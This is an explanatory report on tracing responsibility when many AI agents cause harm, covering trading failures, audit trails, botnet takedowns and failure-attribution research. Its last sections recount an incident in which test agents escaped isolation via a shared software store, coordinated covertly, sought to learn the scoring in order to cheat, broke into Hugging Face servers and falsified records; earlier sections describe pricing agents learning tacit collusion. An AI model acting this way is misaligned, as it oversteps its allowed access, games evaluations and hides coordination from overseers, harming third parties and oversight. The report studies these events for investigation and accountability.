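The servers ran a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The update reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the code that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because the moved code no longer stopped it.

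Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second. In 37 stocks, it accounted for over half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their screen did not display the limit, and the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders.

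The engineers then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the cause. They would have done better to disconnect the system before diagnosing the problem, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

### Checks, pauses and labels

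Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes or duplicates. The controls must also cover customers who trade through the broker's connection, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

Knight had several such controls, but they checked orders before the faulty program received them. In its compliance review, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if that program failed. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013), which is under 3% of what the accident cost.

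A check has to come after the last component that can create an action. For a fleet of agents, this means checking the final call to a service, such as a payment service, as well as the coordinator's plan.

Pre-trade checks had more mixed results in a 2022 error at Citigroup. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. The trader had also dismissed a pop-up that contained 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines. The hard limits prevented a far larger loss, but the warnings did not stop the trader. Such limits probably work better than public cases suggest, because blocked orders rarely make the news.

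Exchanges can also stop trading altogether. According to the official account of the Flash Crash, the five-second pause stopped the fall, but Aldrich and colleagues were not sure. They found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. This happened so soon after the pause that either event, or both, could explain the recovery. They described this finding as preliminary.

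American exchanges later introduced price bands. For most large shares, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. No trade can take place outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Bands prevent trades like the one-cent sale of Accenture, but pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. These funds were hard to value while some of their shares were not trading.

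China had a worse experience with the market-wide circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016. The breaker closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. The early closures probably happened in part because traders who saw the threshold approaching hurried to sell while they still could. Anyone who builds circuit breakers for agents will need to consider how the agents behave just before one trips.

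The European Union has also made algorithms easier to identify. Its MiFID II rules, in force since January 2018, require firms to mark orders that come from an algorithm and record which algorithm made the decision and which carried it out. Firms must also be able to cancel all their orders at once in an emergency. Marking helps investigators ask a firm about one program instead of a whole trading desk. But each firm chooses its own labels, so the labels do not show when two firms run the same software. There is little evidence that marking prevents harm rather than just making it easier to investigate.

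### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Flash Crash also showed American regulators that they had no single record of trading. The E-mini was relatively easy to study because it trades on one exchange, but shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, which kept separate records. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a Consolidated Audit Trail covering every order in American shares and options. The trail is probably the largest attempt so far to log what machines belonging to many firms do.

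Brokers and exchanges report when they receive, route, change, cancel or carry out an order. The system links these events into one history of the order, much as Google's Dapper links the steps of a request. Each customer has the same identifier at every broker, so somebody who splits a scheme between five brokers appears as one person. The identifiers distinguish firms and customers rather than individual programs. Firms have until the next morning to report, so the trail is useful for audit and attribution but not for stopping anything while it is happening.

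The system took a long time to build. The first company hired to run it lost the job in 2019, and brokers began reporting in 2020. Customer information was not fully reported until 2024, almost 12 years after the rule.

The technology has handled far more data than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected about 58 billion records a day, but by the mid-2020s the system was taking in several hundred billion, at least as many as the daily actions of the billion-agent fleet.

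Running the system cost roughly $250 million a year by then, several times the original estimates. If it records 400 billion events on each of 250 trading days, that is about $2.50 per million events. At that price, logging every action of the fleet would cost about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of what the fleet spends on tokens. This figure is a lower limit, because an agent's action may involve pages of text, while a trading event is a short record with fixed fields. The figure also excludes the firms' own reporting costs, which are much larger. In 2016 the SEC expected the industry to spend about $1.7 billion a year in total.

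The harder arguments have been about who pays for the trail and who can see its data. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers, but a federal appeals court overturned it in July 2025. The company that manages the trail for the exchanges proposed a similar plan that September. FINRA objected in a letter by its lawyer, Johnson (2025), and in *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2025), SIFMA, a brokers' association, asked the SEC to reject the plan.

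Critics also object that the trail lets the government look through the trades of millions of people it does not suspect of anything. Some investors sued in 2024, arguing that this was an unconstitutional search. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individuals' names, addresses and years of birth. A further change would delete names and other personal data already in the system, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Files Fuzzy Amendment to Financial Audit Trail System* (2025).

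The argument intensified again in July 2026 after case files leaked from the SEC. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, reports that the American Securities Association took the leak as proof that holding personal data is a continuing risk. The leak involved case files, so it is weak evidence about the trail's own security, but the SEC reads both the files and the trail.

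Removing customers' names from the records may not weaken attribution much, because an investigator can still trace a customer by number and then ask the broker who it is. This works only if the broker knows its customer and is required to answer.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, as Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports. The agency would take over the consolidated audit trail from 29 exchanges and associations and pay for it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would still report substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. More than 16 years after the Flash Crash, regulators and firms have a working audit trail but have not settled who should own it.

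Even with such a log, investigators may not be able to tell which of two firms acted first, although an exchange can put the orders it receives in sequence. The proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two firms' clocks could differ by up to 100 milliseconds. At Knight's pace, a firm could make about 150 trades in that time. Aldrich and colleagues argued that finding the cause of a crash requires data accurate to the millisecond.

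### High prices with nobody at fault

An audit trail is least useful when every entry in it looks normal. The clearest example is pricing software that learns to avoid competing.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated a market in which programs set prices repeatedly and could see each other's previous prices, but could not communicate. Nobody told the programs to cooperate. For each situation, a program kept a running estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each price it could charge. After every round it updated the estimate for the price it had just used:

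new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The program usually chose the price with the highest Q but sometimes tried another at random.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome on a scale from 0, the profit under normal competition, to 1, the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly:

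Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In most of their experiments, Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9. To see why prices stayed high, they forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which made it unprofitable. Adding competitors weakened the effect, but Δ was still 0.56 with four firms.

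The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market that never changed, and real firms would not wait that long. But Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models reached high prices quickly. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went, even though none of the instructions asked for collusion. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in simulations that trading programs can also learn to earn collusive profits without communicating.

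There is also some evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from each station's pricing, so the result is less certain than one from a simulation. But it is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station set better prices.

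No pricing program in these cases is faulty, and none made an agreement with another, which is what competition law mostly prohibits. An overseer could instead track margins across a whole market, or test pricing programs against each other before firms use them.

### What the open internet lacks

Supervision of trading is slow, expensive and incomplete, but regulators can usually find out who placed an order. Three features of markets make this possible.

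The first is that firms need a licence to trade. A broker has capital to lose, staff who must answer questions, and a licence that a regulator can revoke. On the open internet, anyone can start an agent, usually without a licence.

Trading also happens in few places. Even in the US stock market, which is fragmented for a financial market, 29 exchanges and associations could take charge of a single audit trail. AI agents, by contrast, can meet on any website, in any shared document or through direct messages.

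Finally, trading orders share a common format. Price, quantity, time and account mean the same thing to everyone, so a computer can reject an order that is too large. A limit like that cannot detect a misleading sentence in an agent's message. Agent identifiers would supply one missing field, and would help most where somebody can link them to a responsible owner.

Other companies could partly take the place of brokers. Payment networks can refuse purchases above a limit, whatever the agent's reasons. Cloud providers and companies that sell access to models know who pays them and can cut off a customer. These gatekeepers cover a large share of commercial agents, so rules like 15c3-5 could plausibly work for those agents. Such rules would offer much less protection against an agent that runs a downloaded model on somebody's own computer and never spends money.

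## What do botnets show about devices that nobody watches?

Home routers, security cameras and cheap TV boxes connect to the internet with no broker or payment network to check what they do. Criminals sometimes take over many of them to form a botnet, which the US Justice Department describes as a collection of infected computers that somebody controls as a group without the owners' knowledge or permission. Botnets often carry out denial-of-service attacks, in which the devices send a website more traffic than it can handle.

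Each device in a botnet contributes very little to an attack. In 2016 the French hosting company OVH reported an attack that reached 1 terabit per second and came from 145,000 devices, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. Each device sent about 7 megabits per second on average, roughly what one high-definition video stream uses.

Botnets show that attackers can take over a fleet of cheap devices when the devices share a flaw and their owners don't watch them. A camera that is attacking a website usually still works as a camera, so its owner has no reason to check it.

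### Counting Mirai

The best-studied case is Mirai, a botnet that appeared in August 2016 and took over devices that still had their factory passwords. Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*.

The researchers could not inspect the devices, so they recorded everything sent to 4.7 million internet addresses. Infected devices searched for new victims by contacting addresses roughly at random, and a shortcut in Mirai's code gave each of these messages a recognisable number. Chance alone would have produced about 86 messages with that number in the whole data set, but the researchers recorded 116.2 billion, from 55.4 million addresses.

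There were far fewer devices than addresses, because internet providers often give the same device a new address. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore counted only the devices that were searching at the start of each hour. By this measure, Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, settled at 200,000 to 300,000 in September, and peaked at about 600,000 in late November. The total number of addresses was more than 90 times the peak. Counting agents by their accounts or network addresses could similarly overstate how many there are.

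The count was possible because every infected device behaved in the same odd way. Shared code made the devices all vulnerable at once, but it also let outsiders recognise them without their owners' help.

It was harder to find out what the devices were, and the researchers could identify less than a third of the responses that infected devices gave to internet-wide scans. Most of the identifiable devices were routers, security cameras and video recorders, and the makers with the most infections were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. The design choices of a handful of manufacturers had largely determined which devices Mirai could infect.

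### Finding the operators

The infected devices revealed little about who controlled them. On 21 September 2016, Mirai attacked the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, and the site went offline for several days. Krebs then spent months looking for Mirai's author, known as Anna-Senpai. C4ISRNET's *Researcher IDs author of massive Mirai botnet code* (2017) reports that he noticed the programming skills on Anna-Senpai's forum profile closely matched those on Paras Jha's LinkedIn page. Jha was the 20-year-old president of a two-person company that sold protection against denial-of-service attacks.

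The FBI was also investigating, and Krebs had let Google, which had taken over protecting his site, give the FBI its data on the attack. In TechTarget's *FBI: How we stopped the Mirai botnet attacks* (2019), the agent in charge said Mirai's creators hid their tracks very well. They even planted evidence against somebody in Turkey. But data about their anonymous accounts helped identify them, and they had bragged to friends. Jha and two others pleaded guilty in December 2017, 16 months after the first infections.

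By then, other people were running Mirai. Jha had published its code on 30 September 2016, and Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. They could not conclusively link each group to a separate operator. The FBI believes other suspects carried out the October 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. The attack disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter.

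One group of servers repeatedly attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telecoms company. Their infrastructure suggested that the operator was unconnected with the original authors. Bursztein reports that a man later confessed in court to running the attacks and said a rival Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000. The technical records had linked the attacks to a set of servers, but only the confession revealed the principal who paid for them.

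### BadBox, Aisuru and Kimwolf

Botnets have grown since then, and disrupting them has seldom ended the problem.

| Botnet | Estimated devices | First known activity | Disruption | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadBox | Nearly 200,000 a week after the disruption | Discovered in 2023 | 2024 | Succeeded by BadBox 2.0 |
| BadBox 2.0 | Over 10 million | By March 2025 | 2025, for over 500,000 devices | Kept growing |
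| Aisuru | 1–4 million, together with Kimwolf | Late 2024 | March 2026 | See Kimwolf, its offshoot |
| Kimwolf | Over 2 million in January 2026 | October 2025 | March 2026 | New version active in August 2026 |
| Sality | Over 15,000 when disrupted | 2003 or earlier | August 2026 | Clean-up still to come |

These botnet sizes are rough estimates. The figure of 10 million for BadBox 2.0 comes from Google, which sued the alleged operators, while Fox News cites the security firm HUMAN's March 2025 count of just over 1 million active infections. The total number of devices ever compromised will exceed the number active at any one time, and the botnet was also growing. For Aisuru and Kimwolf, even Akamai, which helped to disrupt them, gave a range of 1 million to 4 million.

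Many BadBox devices were already infected when people bought them, and others became infected during setup, when users downloaded apps, according to an FBI warning reported in FOX 5 Atlanta's *BADBOX 2.0 Botnet alert*. An owner could therefore have changed every password and still had an infected TV box.

Kimwolf attracted wide attention within weeks because of its size. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that it briefly topped a worldwide ranking of domain names by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Its spread depended partly on another shared flaw. A researcher tested the TV box models most common in the botnet and found that virtually all of them shipped with the same risky setting switched on, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). KrebsOnSecurity also reported in January that Kimwolf was surprisingly common in government and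 corporate networks, so professional IT departments had missed it too.

In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts their combined size at over 3 million devices. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs's site. Canadian police arrested an alleged Kimwolf operator in May, about three months after KrebsOnSecurity publicly named him.

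A new version of Kimwolf was still running in August. It had been active since February, before the seizures, so it wasn't simply a response to them. Researchers don't know whether the same people run it. TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices* cites researchers who found that, by December 2025, Kimwolf had already come back from several earlier takedowns.

### Cutting botnets off

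In the March operation, American investigators seized domain names and virtual servers that the botnets used, while Canadian and German authorities targeted the people who ran the botnets. Investigators didn't go after the 3 million infected devices one by one, but without control servers those devices receive no new commands.

A few internet providers can also affect very many devices. On the day of the attack on Krebs, ten networks contained 44.3% of Mirai's infections, and 100 networks contained 78.6%. By the end of February 2017, infections had fallen by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia, 90.2% at the Vietnamese provider VNPT and 80.2% at Claro. These three accounted for about 30% of the total fall. Antonakakis and colleagues took this as a sign that some providers had acted, but they had no direct evidence of what the providers did.

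In November 2016, a new version of Mirai knocked 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers' routers offline. The company could update the routers remotely, so it repaired them quickly and with little work for customers. But the flaw was in the remote management system itself, so the case shows both the risk and the value of central control.

The Sality botnet ran for at least 23 years. Its infected computers passed messages directly to one another, so there was no central server to seize. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) describes how authorities and the security company CrowdStrike used these connections to cut more than 15,000 computers off from the operators. CrowdStrike called the operation its most complex takedown to date. The design probably helped Sality survive, but it can't explain all 23 years, since the police also have to decide which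 botnets are worth the effort. The newest version of Kimwolf likewise avoids depending on any company that a court could order to disconnect it.

Police have also targeted websites that sell attacks. The FBI agent on the Mirai case said his agency should have looked at this market earlier. Police closed Mirai's main competitor shortly before the attack on Krebs, and the closure emboldened Mirai's creators. The Justice Department acknowledges in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* that such services have kept multiplying in recent years.

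A takedown removes a botnet's controller but doesn't fix the flaw the botnet exploited. KrebsOnSecurity reports that after a security firm disclosed how Kimwolf spread, other botnets copied the method and competed for the same devices.

### Reaching the owners

Somebody still has to clean or replace the devices, and oversight has worked least well at this step. Conficker, a botnet of Windows computers that appeared in 2008, is a good test because its creators abandoned it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected six years after defenders had taken over its control system. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the centres had no visible effect on the clean-up rate.

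Warning the owner of a camera is even harder. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that there is no public indication of who owns such a device and no established way to send the owner a message. But an internet provider knows which customer pays for a connection, so it can pass on a warning.

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested this with 220 customers of a medium-sized internet provider who had Mirai infections. The provider emailed some customers, quarantined others and gave a third group no warning. Quarantine restricted customers' internet connection and showed them instructions for removing the infection.

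Quarantine cleared 92% of infections within 14 days. Email had no observable effect compared with no warning. But 58% to 74% of infections among customers who received no warning also disappeared, in this trial and on two other networks, probably in part because restarting a device removes Mirai. Only 5% of the customers had another infection in the following five months.

These results are encouraging for providers that are willing to interrupt a paying customer's service. They may not carry over to BadBox, where restarting a device doesn't remove the preinstalled malware. The owner may have to throw away a TV box that seems to work.

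### Making manufacturers responsible

Bursztein, who helped measure Mirai, recommended that manufacturers stop using default passwords and make updates automatic. Governments have since turned parts of this advice into law.

Britain's product security rules came into force in April 2024. They ban universal default passwords on consumer devices and require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. A company can choose a short period, as long as it says so. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

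The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, new products will also need secure default settings and security updates, normally for at least five years.

There is little evidence yet that these laws reduce infections. Aisuru and Kimwolf both appeared after the British rules took effect, but most of the infected devices were in other countries, so this is weak evidence of whether the rules work. The password ban addresses the flaw that Mirai used, but it would not have covered the risky setting on Kimwolf's TV boxes. The European rules on default settings probably will cover it.

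Enforcement is likely to be the weak point. Dahua and Cisco have reputations and customers to lose, but many of the TV boxes came from little-known brands, and some carried the label "Made in China. Overseas use only." Regulators can also act against importers and sellers within their reach. The laws mainly cover new products, while cameras and routers can stay in use for years after their makers stop supporting them.

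### When there is no controller

People probably neglect AI agents less often than devices, because an agent costs money to run. But tokens for the billion-agent fleet cost only $68 per agent each year, and a company could easily keep paying that after the employee who set up an agent has left.

Faulty agents may also be harder to recognise from outside than infected devices. A camera has no good reason to contact thousands of unfamiliar machines, but a shopping agent might contact thousands of shops on an ordinary day. If a shared flaw makes agents buy the wrong product, their mistaken purchases may carry no identifying mark like Mirai's telltale number.

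The biggest difference is that a botnet has a hostile controller. Somebody gives the orders, so investigators can seize a server or make an arrest and stop many devices at once. A fleet can do harm with nobody giving harmful orders, as the trading programs did in the Flash Crash. (The analogy is much closer if an attacker hijacks the agents.)

Even Mirai caused some of its worst damage by accident. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attack on Dyn was probably aimed at gaming services, and that the famous websites went down as a side effect. The man behind the Deutsche Telekom outage said he had wanted to control the routers quietly and never meant to disable them, but his code was faulty. Police arrested him in February 2017, about three months after Deutsche Telekom began repairing the routers. Customers would have needed the same repair if a careless software update had caused the outage,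 though there would have been no criminal to find.

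## After an incident, can investigators tell which agents caused it?

When there is no hostile controller, investigators must first decide what it means for one agent among many to cause harm.

### Necessary causes and shares of blame

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works badly when agents can replace each other. Suppose a harm occurs only if agent A acts together with agent B or agent C, and all three act. A is a cause under this test, because there would have been no harm without it. Neither B nor C is, because if either one had not acted, A and the other would still have caused the harm. Yet A could not have caused the harm without at least one of them.

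Some legal scholars prefer a looser test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to produce the harm. B and C both pass this test, because each completes a pair with A. But the test still gives only a yes or no, so it can't show that A mattered more.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, assigns each agent a share of the harm. The calculation brings in the agents one at a time and records how much harm each one adds. An agent's share is the average amount it adds over every possible order of joining.

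| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 15 | 15 |

The shares always add up to the whole harm. To calculate them exactly for n agents, an investigator needs to know how much harm each of the 2^n possible groups of those agents would have done. For 30 agents, that is about 1.07 billion groups.

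To make this manageable, the investigator can draw orders at random and average the harm assigned to each agent across them. With 30 agents and 1,000 random orders, the investigator has to work out the harm for about 30,000 groups. If the total harm is 90 and adding agents never reduces the harm, each estimated share will usually be within 3 of the exact one.

Each of those 30,000 questions is about what one group would have done without the others. Because that never happened, the investigator has to rerun the system or guess. The shares also measure contribution rather than fault. In the travel booking, the airline's website would get a share of the blame for the wrong ticket, because nobody could have bought the ticket without it.

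### Finding the decisive error in a log

Most researchers who study failed agent teams ask the simpler question of which agent made the decisive error and at which step. The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed tasks in which human experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best method in the original experiments identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

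Attribution accuracy rose a lot in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a language model map which steps used information from which earlier steps, then trace each suspicious step's effects to the final result. In one case, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent misread it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The system correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. Across all 184 failures, it found the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached 69.6% and 46.2% with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but that test also supplied the correct answer to each task, which a real investigator may not have.

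The results depend heavily on the test. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that researchers created by replaying a successful run up to some point and inserting one error. On 300 of these, Deng and colleagues' system found the step with the error 80.3% of the time. But the runs average only seven or eight steps, and a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 natural failures that average 156 steps. Typically, another 48 steps followed the decisive error. In one travel plan, an agent mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of two nights, and later checks fixed a different budget mistake but not this one. The best method they tested found the exact step in 24.1% of cases. It named the right role in 51.1%, but always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would score 40.3%.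 Luo and colleagues' system did about as well, finding the exact step in 23.6% of cases.

Automated attribution is cheap. Luo and colleagues' system used about 22,000 tokens on each of these long failures. If the billion-agent fleet had one such failure for each of its 21,700 harmful actions a day, and tokens cost $1 per million, analysing them all would cost less than $500 a day, but the system would be wrong about the exact step in more than three-quarters of cases.

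People also disagree about what caused a failure. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators examined the same failure, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In more than a third of pairs, the chosen steps were over 20 steps apart. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 289 failures to three experts, who disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one analyst may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code.

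In and colleagues conclude that models look bad at attribution only because the tests accept a single answer. This explains part of the low scores, but probably not all of them, because the models often miss the step that reviewers agreed on after discussing their disagreements. In and colleagues also suggest collecting several explanations and starting repairs with the steps that every analyst blames, which is sensible either way.

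Some disagreement comes from the definitions, so two investigators could agree on every fact and still name different agents. Suppose one agent makes up a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, the first agent is at fault because it introduced an error that nobody repaired. Under the rules in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the checker is at fault because the team could still have recovered until the check failed.

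Better records make attribution more accurate. Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this omission makes at least 21% of the dataset's failures impossible to attribute reliably. In their own collection of 220 failures, adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised accuracy at identifying the responsible agent from 54% to 66%, and at identifying the faulty step from 17% to 30%.

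A simpler design can also help. Amine Barrak's 2025 study of traceable pipelines used three agents in a fixed order: a planner, an executor and a critic. Each passed on its work in a set format, and the system saved a record at every stage, so an investigator could see where a right answer became wrong. The structured hand-offs also made the final answers more accurate. This design suits narrow agents with fixed roles much better than a coordinator that divides up the work as it goes.

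### Can a transcript show the cause?

Investigators can use a list of common failures as a guide. The best known, MAST (Cemri et al., 2025), lists 14 ways teams of agents fail, including bad design, poor coordination and missing checks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that MAST covers more than 1,600 traces, and that poor coordination and design did as much harm as the errors of individual models. But missing checks are also common in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run does not show that it caused the failure.

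Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished transcript. In their example, a safety test in which attackers try to make agents do something unsafe, about 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent through an online service's response. But about 85% of the test's tasks delivered the attack that way, so the figure may reflect only the test's design and not any special danger in such responses.

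Their remedy is an experiment in which the investigator restores the system to a point partway through the task, changes only the suspected cause, lets the agents continue, and compares the result with an unchanged run. In a similar test by Chen and colleagues, rerunning suspicious steps raised accuracy in identifying the step at fault from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain was modest, and the method requires a working copy of the whole system.

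Restoring a system exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined when a tool would fail. Saving that position too removed every difference.

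An investigator who had compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that the replay was faithful. This experiment did not include a language model, which could make replay harder. A model that runs on a supplier's servers may not give the same answer twice, so investigators may have to run each version many times and compare the averages.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most thorough investigation of a large group of agents so far concerns the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way.

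OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. Some noticed signs of other agents there and began to use it as a message board. About 1,200 agents joined the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat on tasks they could not solve. They believed the scoring program would check their transcripts for how they had got the flag. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

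*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning.

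The reconstruction was possible mainly because one company had run every agent and kept these records. The agents also began their messages with "zz" and signed them with names they had chosen, which helped the investigators pick out the 1.2 million relevant entries from about 20 million. Most of these entries were fragments of about 6,000 files, which left roughly 63,000 messages to interpret.

The investigators also drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, to check how much they were missing. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so the investigators had to work them out.

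What the investigators found depended heavily on how OpenAI selected the transcripts. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts that staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it added 1,196 covering agents that had used the board, whether or not they had broken into anything. Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that they discovered only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some project, was the name of an agent. That agent had organised much of the work on the board. A search for the agents that do the damage can easily miss the ones that organise others.

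Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These AI analysts produced over a thousand pages of analysis, but the investigators call them "often-unreliable". They made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time, and tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They still thought the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. It cost about $300 per transcript.

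About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently only in small tests, though the investigators could have missed subtler cases.

Several things remain unknown. A small part of the communication took place elsewhere and is missing from the data. OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July after an earlier security problem, erasing the messages agents had left there. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same moment on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

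They also could not run the main model, an internal research prototype behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. That ruled out the sort of experiment Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend, at least during the investigation.

### Which agent caused the attack?

The records show who did what in some detail.

| Time (UTC) | Agent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
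| Late on 8 July | PHASEONE10841 | Sets up the main message board |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 | Finds a restricted data set on Hugging Face, then asks the board for login details |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | 38148c | Finds working login details on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | 38148c | Finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | JAN183411 | Gets its own code to run on Hugging Face's servers |

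Probably none of these agents passes the but-for test. Another message board had already existed for about five hours when PHASEONE10841 set up the main one, so the agents might have found each other anyway. Hundreds of agents were working on the attack by the time JAN183411 succeeded, and another might have succeeded soon afterwards. The case for necessity is strongest for 38148c, which made two of the discoveries, but others were searching for the same things. Removing any one of the other agents would have changed very little, because over 90% of those active on the board at the time joined in.

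The Shapley value would give each of the 700 agents a share of the responsibility, but estimating those shares from 1,000 random orders of the agents would take 700,000 reruns of an attack that lasted for days.

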